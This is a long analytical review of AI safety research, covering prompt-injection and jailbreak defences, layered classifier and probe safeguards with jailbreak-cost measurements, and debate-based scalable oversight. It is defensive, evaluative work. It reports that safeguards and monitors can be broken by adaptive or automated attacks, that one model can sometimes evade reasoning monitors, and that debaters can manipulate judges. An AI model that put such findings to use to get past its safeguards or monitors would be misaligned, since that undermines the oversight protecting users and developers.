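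I would call these four families degenerating if designers keep answering each break with another method tested on old attacks. It may be too early to say this of the whole field. Image defences had a similar run of failures by 2016, and a year later Madry's group published the method that survived. The most likely equivalent for prompt injection is a design that restricts what the whole system can do, whatever the model has read. One such design, Progent, held against an adaptive attack in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), but that was a single handmade attack. Jailbreak defences have no obvious equivalent, because the harm lies in the answer itself.

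### What defence training costs

A defence can also fail by making the model less useful. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, measured this for the StruQ series on 97 tasks that require using tools over several steps, such as arranging travel or making a payment. The table gives the share of tasks each version completed.

| Underlying model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign | Meta SecAlign |
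|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion weights) | 86.6% | 80.4% | 63.9% | 85.6% (on Llama 3.1) |
| Mistral (7 billion weights) | 50.5% | 14.4% | 1.0% | not tested |

The tasks contained no real attacks, but Li and Zhao added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the material that the models read. Some of the loss may therefore come from false alarms that would be rarer in ordinary use. These false alarms can't explain all of the loss, because many failures came at the first step, before the model had read any of this material. The Llama version of StruQ took a valid first step in only 23% of tasks, compared with 97% without the defence. It still completed 80% of the tasks, so it usually recovered when it tried again, whereas SecAlign on Mistral almost never recovered.

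The same training sometimes weakened the models' resistance. On 289 attacks written to avoid obvious warning words, the undefended Llama model refused 83%, the StruQ version 37% and the SecAlign version 27%. The StruQ version also refused about 70% of 61 harmless technical texts. Li and Zhao conclude that the models had learned to react to surface features such as suspicious words. This would explain why a defence can do well on a fixed list and badly elsewhere.

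Other tests might have missed this damage. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared five defences and found that they had little effect on most models' answers to maths and logic questions. Such questions do not require a model to use tools or recover from its own mistakes. A designer who reports only question-and-answer scores can therefore overlook most of the damage to a model that carries out tasks.

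Meta SecAlign lost only about one percentage point of usefulness, compared with almost 23 for SecAlign on Llama. Laudan would count this as a solved problem, and a company choosing a model would probably agree. The designers made real progress on usefulness, but not on resistance to adaptive attacks. *AutoDojo* suggests that the two goals are hard to combine. Among the defences it tested, those that seemed to protect best reduced usefulness the most. The most effective one overall, a system-level design called CaMeL, reduced it the most on four of the five models.

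### The case for a milder verdict

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their own argument. One is that the field looks worse because defences are now tested on a more realistic problem, and so fail more often. Researchers could have limited text attacks to a fixed length, for example, which would have been as artificial as the problem Gilmer criticised for images, but most chose to face attackers who can type anything.

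I find this a persuasive defence of the researchers' choice of problem, but not of their testing methods. Someone who claims to study real attackers has even less reason to rely on a list of old prompts. Rando and colleagues want papers to state whether they aim to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding, and they recommend small, well-defined problems for the second purpose. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and warns that research on language models risks repeating past patterns.

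Another objection is that jailbreaks may be easier to stop than adversarial examples. An image classifier has to label every picture correctly, and a label that is right for one picture is wrong for another. A language model only has to avoid certain outputs, which are wrong in every context, so a defender could check the outputs and ignore the endless variety of inputs.

Some good evidence suggests that research on jailbreak defences is repeating the pattern. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences meant to keep a model from revealing secrets, using an attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The one that held used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

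A secret is easy to look for, however, because the defender knows exactly what it is. Dangerous knowledge can take many forms, and a person may be able to assemble it from individually harmless answers. A filter for such knowledge needs its own criteria for what is harmful, which brings back the problem of definition. Checking outputs is therefore a strong defence when someone can specify exactly what must not appear, but a much less certain one otherwise.

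### Average and worst cases

The most common reason for optimism is that newer models are harder to attack. *Position* accepts that the average success rate of attacks may be falling but holds that the worst case has hardly changed. Xu and colleagues reported success rates for thirteen attacks on ten models, so a rough check is to compare each model's average with the success rate of the attack that worked best on it.

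| Model | Year | Average of 13 attacks | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 59.2% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 61.6% | 99.0% |
| o1-mini | 2024 | 16.8% | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 23.2% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 23.6% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 61.8% | 95.0% |

Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and o1-mini, the average attack success rate fell by 72%, but the rate for the most successful attack fell by only 28%. Two of the newer models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were no safer than GPT-3.5 Turbo by either measure. Xu and colleagues also checked whether training on the public test questions explained the newer models' improvement, and concluded that it could not explain all of it.

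More recent models seem to have improved in the worst case too. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with four families of automated attack. An adaptive search succeeded on about 10% to 12% of the prompts that each model answered, compared with 64% to 80% for the most successful attacks on the better models in the table. The two studies used different requests and attacks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The second study also used no human attackers, who have often done better than automated ones. Not every version was safer than the one before it, and the success rate of one-shot persuasion ranged from 0.7% to 9.5% across the three models.

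Even a real improvement in the models would not show that published defences work. Xu and colleagues suggest that the improvement comes from training models to reason about safety rules, from extensive testing by outsiders and from combining protections, but they did not test these causes separately. In *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026), Mia, Wu and colleagues argue that because newer models already refuse many harmful requests, researchers should judge a defence by how much it adds to the model's own resistance. A defence that lets 5% of attacks through has achieved a lot if 60% would otherwise have succeeded, but almost nothing if only 6% would have.

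As with Laudan's tally, how much the average matters depends on whether attackers reuse known methods or keep looking for one that works. A defence that lets through 10% of attacks offers little protection against a persistent attacker. If ten different requests would serve the attacker equally well, and each has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 65%.

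## Do the layered safeguards on deployed models count as progress?

Companies that sell language models protect them with several layers of safeguards, so an attacker who gets past one still has to get past the others. These safeguards are the best evidence against the pessimism of Rando and colleagues, because some now take far more time and money to break than earlier ones did.

The innermost layer is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Companies surround this with classifiers, separate models that score the user's message, the answer or both, and block what scores as dangerous. Anthropic adds access controls and after-the-fact monitoring. OpenAI has a similar arrangement and is stricter with accounts it considers risky.

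Layers help most when they make different mistakes. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of harmful answers get past both. If they miss the same answers, the second filter adds nothing.

### Anthropic's classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used one classifier for users' messages and another for the model's answers. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate training examples of both. They then added translations, rewordings and known attacks. The output classifier updates its score with every token (a word or part of one), so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

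The team focused on universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on nearly every question in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A non-expert would need many detailed, reliable answers to build such a weapon, so a method that extracts all of them is much more dangerous than one leaked answer.

To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get it to answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype did answer some of the questions, and the test showed only that no attack got more than six answered in full detail.

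The prototype also refused too many harmless requests, so the team trained a second version. Compared with the model alone, this version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of attacks held back from its training, while the model alone blocked 14%. But people had attacked only the strict prototype, so the paper did not show that any one system was both hard for people to break and practical to use.

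### The 2026 successor

Further testing uncovered attacks that evaded both classifiers, partly because the output classifier was not given the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that scores the answer together with the question. They predicted that this would make the system harder to break, then had people attack it.

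The new classifier cost 50% more to run, so the next two revisions were about saving money. In the first, a small classifier checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the second, a probe does the first check. While a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers for each token, and a probe turns these into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w·x + b).

Here x is the model's internal numbers, w and b are values learned in training, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The probe needs little computation because the model has already computed x. For one model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They also average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word does not block an answer.

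The table compares the four designs. An attack is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | High-risk attacks found | Per 100,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 1.87 | 100 | 0.073% |
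| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.89 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.88 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.51 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and fairly certain. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, roughly 110 times as much as the system ultimately refuses. The system can tolerate this many false alarms because a flagged exchange only gets a closer look.

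The new techniques explain little of the fall in refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

The evidence on robustness is even weaker. If the final design were no better than the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would produce three or four high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Together, the three newer designs let through 8 attacks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest design's rate, which is harder to attribute to chance. But the four designs guarded different models, and the team changed the questions and rewards over time.

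A footnote gives another reason for caution. Participants in the paid programme found no attack that got the third design to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final design also went about 1,700 hours without such an attack, and outside experts could still find one.

Even a successful attack may make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the older attacks to difficult science questions, on which the model normally scored 74%. Its accuracy fell to 32% under one attack and 49% under the other. Neither refusal rates nor attack success rates measure this protection, though a better attack might reduce accuracy less.

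### Google's probes

Google DeepMind has also put probes into user-facing versions of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to screen for because people who defend computers ask very similar questions.

The probes' main problem was that those trained on short messages did badly on long ones, where averaging over thousands of tokens can hide a few harmful sentences. Training on long messages would have fixed this, but at more than ten times the training cost. Kramár and colleagues instead designed probes that respond to the highest-scoring tokens or short passages. The best of these were about as accurate as a full language model doing the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

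They also combined the two, so that the probe classifies the clear cases and sends only the uncertain ones to the language model. When it sent on about 8% of cases, the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the error bars are wide. A cheaper setting still did better than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

Kramár and colleagues deliberately chose test data that differed from the training data, so the results on long messages are a real success on evidence not used to develop their techniques. But they write that these techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". The Gemini work is good evidence that monitoring can be inexpensive to run, but it provides no evidence that monitoring has become harder to evade.

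### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests safeguards by trying to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried. It also describes two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to break the second's, roughly a 40-fold rise.

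That comparison covers two models, which the institute does not name. The first was jailbroken through a weakness that was already public, while the second required a new attack, so some of the rise may come from fixing a known weakness. The institute attributes the rise to additional layers of protection, including Anthropic's classifiers, and to more effort to find and fix jailbreaks.

Progress elsewhere was uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same month, the institute's Xander Davies (2025) gave figures of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models did not resist attacks much better, with capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute concluded that the effort companies put into defences mattered most.

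In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once the search for jailbreaks can be automated, the number of hours an expert needs to find one becomes a less useful measure of how strong the safeguards are.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI instead measures how much it costs to jailbreak a model. In July 2026, its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* compared four models under the same automated attacks. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biology or cyberattacks. Finding a universal jailbreak cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacks found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using its tools would need to spend more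 than $14,000 to find one.

The result for Gemini does not show that Google's probes failed, since they may not have been running on the version FAR.AI tested. The figures are also for an attacker with little skill. Expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models.

### What cost to break measures

Robust accuracy measures how often a model still gets the right answer when the attacker is limited to specified actions, while effort to break measures how much work an attacker needs to achieve a specified goal. The difference matters when every system eventually fails, because a pass-or-fail test against a determined expert would give the institute's two models the same result, even though one took 40 times as long to break.

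Limits on an attacker's time or money also suit claims about jailbreaks, because testers can refute such claims even though the attacker may type anything. If a company says its safeguards withstand 100 hours of expert attack, a tester who breaks them in 20 hours has proved it wrong.

Like robust accuracy, the time and money an attack takes depend on who is attacking. The institute's 7 hours is an upper limit on the least time needed, because a better attacker might be quicker. FAR.AI's $14,000 is an estimate for one set of tools, and someone with better tools might pay less.

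The time needed to find a jailbreak also does not reflect how easily others can copy it. If a hundred people share an attack that took 7 hours to find, that works out to about 4 minutes each. The company can block the attack, so the protection depends on how quickly the company notices it as well as on how hard it was to find. The institute values such delays because they give governments and others time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available.

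### A new hard core?

The older programme's central claim was that training a model on attacks makes it resist new ones. Layered safeguards seem to rest instead on the idea that a system can keep serious misuse difficult even if the model inside it is easy to fool. Kramár and colleagues come close to giving up the older claim. They say that training a model to refuse would be enough if it worked, but that current methods are not robust enough.

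Anthropic's products also fit the newer idea. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra protections that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic could not sell the same model with and without these protections if protection were entirely a property of the model.

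The change is not complete, however. OpenAI put more work into the model's own resistance for GPT-6 Astra, which refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers also depend on the older claim, since Anthropic trains them partly on some attacks and expects them to recognise others. The new programme has probably taken over the old one's methods but does not need them to work as well.

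Narrowing a claim can hide failure, as it did for the Birch group in the invented example. Anthropic's claim is narrow, since it covers a few kinds of weapon and attacks that extract most of the answers, and has little bearing on other harms. But Sharma and colleagues stated these limits before the test and had a reason for them that did not depend on its outcome. They also reported refusals on real traffic and the computing power required alongside robustness, which held them to standards that most earlier designers had avoided.

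The work on chemical and biological weapons looks progressive by Lakatos's conditions. The prediction about exchange classifiers was new and could have failed, and the results favour it, though not by a wide margin. FAR.AI later found that two heavily defended models withstood attacks that broke two others. The 40-fold rise is weaker support than it first appears, because nobody had predicted its size.

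"Several layers are better than one" would make a poor hard core, though. After any break, the company can blame one layer, repair it and keep the general claim. To be refutable, the claim must specify how much attacker effort the layers should withstand, and the company must also report the refusals they cause. Anthropic says that it gave Fable 5's classifiers a wider safety margin than those of earlier models, which blocks more harmless requests. If robustness increased only because the margin was wider, that would be a different trade-off rather than a better method.

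New models can also weaken an existing layer. Some companies monitor the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra can control this reasoning better than its predecessor and can sometimes evade the monitors when told to. It also reports that Astra is much more resistant to jailbreaks, which strengthens another layer.

### Two rival approaches

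Some designers of defences against prompt injection have gone further in limiting the damage by assuming that the model will be fooled and restricting what it can then do. Suppose a user asks an assistant to read a price quote and email a reply to Alice, and the quote contains an instruction to email someone else. A system-level design can block the second email because the address did not come from the user, without having to recognise the instruction as malicious.

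*AutoDojo* tested four such designs (Progent, DRIFT, CaMeL and ROPE) with attacks that adapted to each defence. On a small OpenAI model, the attacks succeeded in 52% of cases with no defence and in 15% to 33% against three of the filters that had stopped most fixed attacks. They succeeded in 7.7% of cases against Progent and 6.4% against DRIFT.

The advantage was greatest when users gave vague orders, such as asking the assistant to do everything on a to-do list. Attacks then succeeded 54% of the time against the filter PIGuard, but at most 11% of the time against Progent, DRIFT or ROPE. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions has little basis for identifying an attack when the user has asked the assistant to follow instructions it finds elsewhere.

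DRIFT made the assistant much less useful. On one model, the assistant completed 46% of ordinary tasks instead of 70%. Progent and ROPE reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points. Their results are encouraging but tentative, because the attacker had only six rounds to improve each attack and four of the benchmark's six authors had helped design ROPE.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design intended to reduce the loss of usefulness. It uses records of similar tasks to set limits on an assistant's behaviour. If the assistant makes unusually many changes or tool calls, the system interrupts and asks it to reconsider. This cut attack success to 1.4% or less on three of four benchmarks. On the hardest, it cut attack success from 38.7% to 16.5% with no loss of usefulness, but that is still a high rate for an assistant that can spend money.

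These designs have a clearer hard core than layered classifiers, and they define more precisely what an attacker should be unable to achieve. But they cannot replace classifiers as a defense against jailbreaks. A jailbreaker is the user, so checking that an instruction came from the user does not help.

The other rival approach is to keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place. This would be especially valuable for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the company's classifiers. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested it by filtering text on potentially dangerous biology out of the training data. The resulting models kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on the missing material. Refusal training would probably fail this demanding test, because attackers can easily remove trained refusals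 from open-weight models.

The result has held only partly for models trained on DNA and protein sequences. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge can persist in filtered models and that common techniques can recover it. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that filtering was effective and selective in protein models but might not withstand further training.

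Even with better filters on its training data, a model that can search the web may find information it never learned, and its developer then needs another way to stop it from using that information. For a company that keeps control of its model, filtering therefore looks more like another layer of safeguards than a replacement for the others.

### Can anyone test a closed system?

Rando and colleagues complained that companies change their models without notice, which makes experiments hard to repeat. Layered safeguards add to the problem. When an attack fails, an outsider may not know whether the model refused, a classifier intervened or the company had recently blocked that particular attack. The company knows, but it has a commercial interest in making its safeguards look effective.

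It can be hard to establish whether an attack has succeeded. Shortly after Claude Fable 5 came out, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Researchers also use different definitions. An attack that got answers to seven of eight questions would be universal by FAR.AI's rule, but it would not be among the attacks that got answers to all eight, which Cunningham and colleagues report separately.

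The companies reply that some secrecy is necessary and that outsiders do test their systems. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their method to protect it. Cunningham and colleagues thank the British institute, its American counterpart and FAR.AI for attacking versions of their system. OpenAI says it uses internal and external testers and checks each new model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds.

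This is a reasonable defence of keeping the design secret, but not the results. Anthropic published the number of attempts, the successful attacks, the refusals and the relative cost, and disclosed that experts had broken one version, all without having to explain how to evade the classifiers. The institute's best-known statistic is harder to use because the two models behind it are unnamed, so nobody can retest them.

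FAR.AI's comparison also answers part of the objection. Its testers did not need to see inside the four systems to find that one cost at least 240 times as much to break as another. But they could not learn from this which layer made the difference. Only the company that runs a system can easily switch its layers off one at a time and repeat the attacks, as Sharma and colleagues did when they compared the model with and without its classifiers. A funder choosing between work on classifiers and work on refusal training needs that breakdown, though a buyer may not.

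## Has scalable oversight made predictions that came true?

Safeguards against jailbreaks limit what people can get out of a model, but they don't help people tell whether its answers are right. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that a judge approves of. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* compares a capable model trained this way to a student tested by a less intelligent teacher. The student may learn to give answers that earn high marks, even ones the student knows are wrong.

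The hard core of scalable oversight is the claim that a weaker judge can get reliable answers from a stronger system with the right procedure. The protective belt includes the choice of procedure, judge and task, and researchers can blame any of these when a test goes badly.

Researchers can test scalable oversight before superhuman systems exist by using judges who know less than present models do. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did much better than either the assistant alone or people without it. That was encouraging, but an assistant that makes mistakes is less dangerous than one that tries to mislead, so most later experiments include an adviser who argues for a wrong answer.

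### How debate is supposed to work

The best-known procedure comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. It has four steps:

1. Two AI debaters see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A judge reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most useful true things.
4. The developers reward the winner at the loser's expense, and repeat the game until both debaters are good at it.

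Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport, because each debater has a reason to raise whatever weakens the other's case. After training, the model can answer questions without holding a debate.

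The debate scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues expected that, if this is true, two debaters playing optimally would both try to tell the truth in the most convincing way.

A problem about prime numbers shows why a short debate might settle a question far too big for the judge to check alone. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2²⁰ (about a million). The judge has time to check whether one number is prime, but not a million. Alice must also say how many primes are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. They repeat this process on that half, and after twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check.

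Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. With ideal debaters, a judge who can do only a modest amount of work (formally, work that grows as a power of the question's size) can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. They warned that the proof was only an analogy for debates between real models and human judges.

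"AI safety via debate" also reported a small experiment in which the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not invent them, and similar restrictions mattered in later experiments.

### Two null results

The first tests with people went badly. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used stories of about 5,000 words. Hired writers argued for a right and a wrong answer to each question and picked supporting quotations. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with each story, too little time to read it. The quotations made them more accurate, but the arguments did not. Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might work only if each side could respond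 to the other.

They tested this suggestion later that year in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They added counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges chose the right answer 72.2% of the time with the arguments and 74.8% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. So the revision produced a new prediction, which failed.

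### A prediction about better debaters

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) changed much more of the set-up. The judges never saw the story, but the debaters could show them short quotations from it, which the software certified as genuine. Judges could also question the debaters, most of whom had experience of competitive debating, and decide when to stop. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time, an arrangement researchers call consultancy. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy.

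By itself, this success is fairly weak evidence, because it came after two designs that hadn't worked. But Michael and colleagues also used it to predict that as speakers improved, judges would become more accurate under debate and less accurate under consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human speakers, judges were no more accurate with debate than with consultancy (78% against 80%), so debate seemed to need skilled debaters. The errors judges made with human speakers also supported the prediction. In 46% of the errors after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater would do less often. In 52% of the errors after consultancies, the consultant had obscured the evidence, which a better consultant would do more often.

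Three months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues reported both trends with AI speakers in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They made a debater more persuasive by generating up to 16 arguments and keeping the one that another model found most convincing. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate judgements, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. Debaters also did better when defending the right answer, and this advantage grew with their skill, as the claim about lying implies. With the most persuasive debaters, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% after a consultancy and 60% without help. For AI judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

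This is the agenda's clearest confirmed novel prediction, because Michael and colleagues could not have fitted it to Khan's data. The two tests were not fully independent, since they used questions from the same collection and Samuel Bowman worked on both.

The part about consultancy is less certain. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out that Khan's AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If a consultant is wrong half the time, always believing it gives an accuracy of 50%, so an accuracy of 54% may reflect a gullible judge. Samuel Arnesen, Michael and a colleague repeated the test with a better-calibrated judge and debaters they had trained to win. Debate was the only procedure in which stronger speakers significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

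*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also helps to explain why debate beats consultancy. In one comparison, called double consultancy, the judge heard from a separate consultant for each answer, but neither consultant replied to the other.

| Questions | Single consultancy | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
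| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

On easy questions, hearing both sides accounts for nearly all of debate's nine-point advantage over a single consultant. On hard questions it accounts for a little under 60%. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't require debaters to expose each other's lies, although that was the reason for proposing debate.

### Judges who can see the evidence

In the story experiments, the judges knew less than the debaters because the researchers had hidden the text from them. A supervisor of a very capable system might instead have all the evidence and fail to understand it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to tasks of this kind, including mathematics, programming and logic, with weaker models as judges. Debate still beat consultancy when the consultant had to argue for a wrong answer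 half the time. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone.

This result limits what the earlier successes show. Parrish found that quotations helped judges even when arguments did not. In the experiments of Michael and Khan, the speakers were the judge's only source of quotations, so some of the benefit probably came from finding evidence rather than testing arguments.

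Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for a rule that would explain the mixed results. They used difficult programming and logic problems whose solutions a computer could check. One model proposed a solution, a second accepted or rejected it and gave reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The table reports macro-F1, which measures how well the judge recognises both correct and incorrect solutions.

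| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in score from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points (+7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

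The critic helped in the three pairings where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and where the judge checked the critic's claims rather than only summarising them. Elasky and colleagues derived this rule from the same five pairings it explains, so the results do not yet confirm it. They propose using it as a test before deployment, where its predictions could turn out to be wrong. Anyone can measure a new critic and a new judge separately, predict whether debate will help, and then run the debate to check.

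Their critic was also free to agree with the solution, so this was a less adversarial contest than the one Irving proposed. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and the rebuttals added nothing measurable. Arnesen and colleagues had also found that judges were as accurate after one round as after two. But in the theory, extra rounds let a judge settle harder questions.

Another procedure may suit very weak judges better than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models try to resolve their differences step by step instead of trying to win. With one pair of models, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% compared with debate, but lowered accuracy by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger judges. If the pattern holds more widely, it counts against debate, because the agenda is meant for cases where the judge is much weaker than the system.

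### People with opinions of their own

People judging real questions usually have opinions about them already, unlike readers of an unfamiliar story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on claims about COVID-19, on which their initial views differed. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known developments in science and technology as topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. A debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but consultancy again didn't help.

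The table summarises the experiments with human judges.

| Task | Without help or beforehand | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, with five minutes' access (2022) | 74.8% | not tested | 72.2% |
| Stories, no access, human debaters (2023) | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Stories, no access, AI debaters (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Claims about COVID-19 (2025) | 61% to 63% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
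| Little-known science and technology (2026) | 41.3% (debate group), 51.3% (consultancy group) | 48.8% | 57.6% |

The improvement in the last row is real, but the final accuracy is unimpressive. The percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 judges. With so few judges, the 95% interval for the final figure runs from about 47% to 68%, so the judges may have done no better than a coin toss. On topics where judges had their own opinions, they were still wrong after 30% to 42% of debates, which would make their verdicts a poor basis for training a powerful system.

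AI judges benefited less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also tested an earlier theoretical suggestion that juries would resist manipulation better than single judges. Groups of people using weighted votes improved from 45.8% to 65.3%. No arrangement of AI judges significantly improved the group's accuracy. The suggestion therefore held for people but not for the models, which would have to do most of the judging if developers automated it.

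Debaters can also exploit a judge's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some versions, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon or extra length. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side on average, whether or not it was defending the truth.

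Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical piece of jargon would probably have less effect than they found. But training would select a debater's arguments in much the same way, by favoring those that won. An honest debater could use the same tricks, and the effects might then cancel out, but they did not test this because only one side used the tricks in each debate.

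### Training models to win

According to *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025), the debate experiments of 2023 and 2024 measured success by the judge's accuracy. But Irving's proposal was about training, and developers care most about whether their model's own answers improve. Training is also a much harder test of the judge, because the debaters keep adapting to its weaknesses, as an adaptive attack does to a defence.

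Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran this test at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, using a smaller model's approval as the reward. They knew the right answers but did not use them in this training.

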